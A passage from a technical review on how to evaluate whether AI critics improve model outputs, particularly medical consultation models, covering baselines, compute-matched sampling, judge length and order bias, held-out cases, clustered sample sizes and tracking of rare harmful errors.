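S₃ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂).

In Kim and colleagues' writing test, the total of 2.78 points splits into 0.97, 0.04 and 1.77. Only the 1.77 points required the critic to read the text. The split is meaningful because Kim and colleagues used the same drafts throughout and counted every revision, good or bad.

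To measure the effect of a critic's comments, developers need to compare the revised consultation with two other second attempts, both made without comments. In the first, the doctor model has no memory of the consultation, which shows how much scores vary by chance. In the second, its prompt includes the first transcript, which shows how much having met the patient before helps. Chance matters most if developers replay only the failures. A model that misses the diagnosis at random in 20% of attempts will get it right in 80% of those replays without any help.

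An editor model can sometimes do better without a critique. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments and edits from more than 7,000 people. They trained one Llama model to comment on replies and another to edit them, then trained a second editor on the same edits with the comments removed. On AlpacaEval, a set of easy requests, the editor without comments scored 67.4 and the one with comments scored 64.4. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, the editor with comments scored higher, at 86.4 against 84.5, and the unedited replies scored 85.0. The margins of error overlap on both tests, but it makes sense that comments would help less when a request is easy.

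The generic advice that a critic is compared with should be good. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had models refine ideas, code and mathematics over 12 turns. After the first few turns, vague requests to improve the work often stopped helping or made correct answers wrong, while requests to change a specific quality reliably changed that quality. Doing better than "improve this" is therefore an easy test. A medical critic should have to do better than a one-page checklist for taking a history, which would include asking whether anyone else at home is ill.

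*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) compares three ways of revising the same first answers, which a small Llama model gave to 254 health queries. The revisions are based on the model's own criticism, automatically generated checklists or checklists written by physicians. Using the same first answers prevents a lucky set of drafts from favouring one method. But the paper treats self-criticism as the lower bound, and rewriting without any criticism could do better or worse. The queries come from HealthBench, a test that marks answers with the same physicians' checklists, so revisions based on those checklists show a ceiling rather than what a realistic critic could do.

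None of the studies in the table of cases reports a model fine-tuned on unrevised dialogues. A fair comparison with such a model would have to account for filtering, because developers usually filter the dialogues before training. Suppose a doctor model reaches the right diagnosis for 600 of 1,000 simulated patients at the first attempt and for 800 after criticism. Training on every dialogue that passes gives the revised set 200 more patients, probably harder ones. Developers can test whether revision itself makes a dialogue better training data by training one model on the original dialogues and another on the revised ones, using only patients diagnosed correctly both times. Training on all 800 would add the benefit of including harder cases, but the model might have diagnosed many of those correctly with extra attempts and no critic.

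### Criticism against more attempts at the same cost

The most careful test using equal numbers of tokens is *Sample More, Reflect Less*, which covers only mathematics problems and small Qwen models. It compares each method with repeated sampling, which uses the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and takes the most common one. No method was significantly better than repeated sampling, which was significantly better in ten of 36 comparisons, six with the two smaller models and four with the 7-billion-parameter one.

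With Self-Refine, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of school problems and 66.7% of competition problems. A single unrevised answer scored the same on both and used about a fifth of the tokens. Independent answers generated with the same total number of tokens as Self-Refine scored 92.3% and 73.0%.

Choosing among conversational replies takes a judge instead of a vote, and judging can lose much of the benefit of generating several. When the models in the same study picked the best of eight answers themselves, the two smaller ones scored 5.3 to 17.3 points lower than a vote among the same answers. The largest scored 1.3 to 2.0 points lower, which could be chance. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that, on 30 competition problems, a vote among independent answers beat repeated re-answering.

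*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested a task closer to conversation, in which a user and a model build up a travel plan, an invoice or a project schedule over several turns and the user then asks for one change. The model has to find everything else the change affects, such as a hotel booking that must move with a flight. Six models got the whole update right in 68.3 to 93.0% of first attempts. With five model calls, rereading and correcting the update added 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points, while choosing among four independent attempts added 3.3 to 12.5. Choosing cost more with some models, but the ranking hardly changed when Kikuta gave the other methods extra calls to match the cost. In most errors, the model missed a necessary change, which is the same kind of mistake as a doctor forgetting to ask a question.

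Trained critics have done better. On Arena Hard, Wang and colleagues' model scored 85.0 with single replies and 88.5 when a reward model (a judge trained to score replies) chose the best of 16. With about as many tokens as the best-of-16 method, it scored 91.0 when trained models criticised and edited each of eight replies and the same reward model chose the best. This is the best result for criticism among these cases at similar token use, but it supports adding criticism to repeated sampling, not using it as a replacement.

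Wang and colleagues also had people compare their full system with single replies on 44 requests. People judged the system's reply better for 16 requests, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. Leaving out the ties, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eleven. Nobody compared the system with the best of 16 replies.

None of these studies replayed conversations with a simulated user. AMIE's two rounds of criticism produced three consultations per patient, so a fair comparison would be with at least three independent consultations, plus as many more as could be generated with the compute used for the critiques. That compute should include tokens read as well as tokens written, since a critic has to read the whole transcript. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it wrote when choosing among eight answers, compared with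 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling.

Waiting time also matters in a live service. A model can write several drafts at once, but the critique can't start until a draft is finished, and the revision can't start until the critique is finished.

Researchers should also report how often the critic changed anything. *Sample More, Reflect Less* tests Reflexion, a method that retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion still scored respectably for the compute it used, because it made only one attempt at each answer.

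### How a biased judge can turn no gain into 65%

Suppose revision brings no real gain and the judge errs equally in both directions. Revised dialogues then win 50% of comparisons. Now suppose that in 30% of pairs the judge picks the revised version for its length or style, and that it judges the other 70% as before. The revised dialogues win

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65,

or 65%, although they are no better. A larger study doesn't help. With 100 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 56 to 74%. With 10,000 pairs it narrows to between 64 and 66%, which makes the imaginary gain look certain.

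In general, if bias decides a share b of the pairs and the revised version wins a share w of the rest, its measured win rate is

W = b + (1 − b) × w.

Setting w to 50% gives the share of pairs that bias would have to decide to account for the whole result, b = 2W − 1. In Self-Refine, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of the automatic votes, so bias would have had to decide 49% of the pairs. That share is large but possible, because the revised replies were longer and models favour their own writing. In ResidencyRL's blinded comparison, excluding ties, bias would have had to decide 79% of the pairs, and it is hard to believe that physicians chose on style alone that often.

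A control condition reduces the problem because the same bias affects the control too. In Yu and colleagues' dialogue test, replies rewritten without a critique scored 75.2% against the first drafts, and replies revised with the best critic's comments scored 90.4%. If bias decided 30% of the pairs in favor of the rewritten reply in both conditions, the rates without it would be 65% and 86%. The critic's advantage would then be 22 points instead of 15, so an equal bias understates the critic's usefulness. But if the critic's comments lengthen replies more than plain rewriting does, the bias is no longer equal and may exaggerate the advantage.

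Developers can estimate b by padding unrevised replies with sentences that add nothing, then having the judge compare the padded versions with the originals. If the padded versions win 65% of the time, bias determines the outcome in at least 30% of those pairs.

### Length, order and held-out cases

When Wang and colleagues had an untrained model comment on and edit its own replies, the average length rose from about 2,200 to 3,587 characters, while the Arena Hard score slipped from 85.0 to 84.6. The simplest precaution is to give every condition the same word limit. Otherwise, researchers can fit a curve to the individual pairs,

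log(w / (1 − w)) = a + k × (extra length of the revised version),

where w is now the chance that the revised version wins. The value of a gives its win rate when both versions are equally long. This can overcorrect, because a missing safety warning also adds words, so it is best to publish the raw and adjusted rates together.

A quicker check is to correlate answer length with score. On HealthBench, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports a correlation of at most 0.08 in either direction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because hard questions may get both longer answers and lower scores, which would hide a judge's preference for length.

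The order in which judges see the versions also matters. The smallest model in *Sample More, Reflect Less* picked the first of eight answers about three quarters of the time, compared with one eighth expected by chance. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring either version on average, and judging each pair in both orders, as Yu and colleagues did, balances it within every pair. Judges also shouldn't know which version was revised. Liévin and colleagues shuffled the two consultations and labelled them "Model A" and "Model B", but even with neutral labels, the text can reveal which one was revised. Wang and colleagues' untrained editor sometimes began with "Here's the edited response", and researchers need to remove such phrases before judging.

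If developers used a set of cases to choose a critic's prompt or a version of the model, those cases can't fairly measure the gain. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counts how often a self-improving agent adopts a new version that only appeared better on a reused benchmark. In five of its 30 runs, always adopting the best scorer led to 76 changes, nine of which were false improvements. The harm was small, since the final agents improved as much on average as they did under the paper's stricter rule. Chance would have a larger effect on results from a small set of medical cases.

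Related cases must also stay in the same set. Kikuta made three sizes of each scenario and put all three in either the development set or the test set. Liévin and colleagues discarded test cases worded too similarly to a training case. In a critic loop, all replays of a vignette should stay in the same set.

### Counting conversations and listing rare harms

The sample size should be the number of conversations, not the number of turns. Turns in one conversation share a patient and any early mistake by the doctor, so they aren't independent. If a study has n dialogues of m turns, and the scores of turns within a dialogue have a correlation of ρ, the turns are worth about

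n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 dialogues of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 turns are worth about 300. The true margin of error is then 2.6 times as wide as a count of turns would suggest.

Repeated tests of the same patient need similar treatment. Liévin and colleagues ran 299 cases three times each and averaged the three scores for each case before calculating margins of error. *Sample More, Reflect Less* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Methods that repeatedly go over their own work lost all 16 comparisons with independent answers. If those were 16 independent results, the odds of losing them all by chance would be one in 65,536. But they came from only six combinations of model and test, which makes the odds one in 64.

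Revision can raise the average score while introducing errors that seriously harm patients. Suppose it improves 990 consultations by 0.2 points each on a five-point scale, but removes the advice to go to hospital from ten others, whose scores each fall by 3 points. The average still rises by 0.17 points. Researchers should therefore count the serious errors that revision removed and, separately, the ones it introduced.

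*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that the company Actava AI retrained in rounds, with a person deciding whether to keep each one. One round raised the average on HealthBench Professional, which uses real clinicians' chats, from 0.503 to 0.601, but the score on a degraded subset fell by 0.252 and the company rejected the round. The company then cleaned the training data, shortened the training, and kept the resulting model, which scored 0.634. A subset that researchers select because its scores fell will always show a fall, so they should compare the drop with the normal variation between two runs of the unchanged model. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the rejected version.

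Even a separate safety score can obscure the cases where the trained model did worse. In ResidencyRL's blinded comparison, physicians rated the trained model's management plan at least as safe as the untrained model's in 96.9% of pairs. They rated it less safe for the other three patients (3.1%), and a safety reviewer would learn more from those three transcripts than from the percentage.

Small test sets also limit what a study can show about rare errors. The ResidencyRL model underrated the urgency of eight of the 200 adversarial cases before training and nine afterwards. With counts this small, training may have made the error somewhat more common or somewhat less common. Researchers who can't test thousands of cases can include more emergencies, provided they report those results separately from the results for ordinary consultations.
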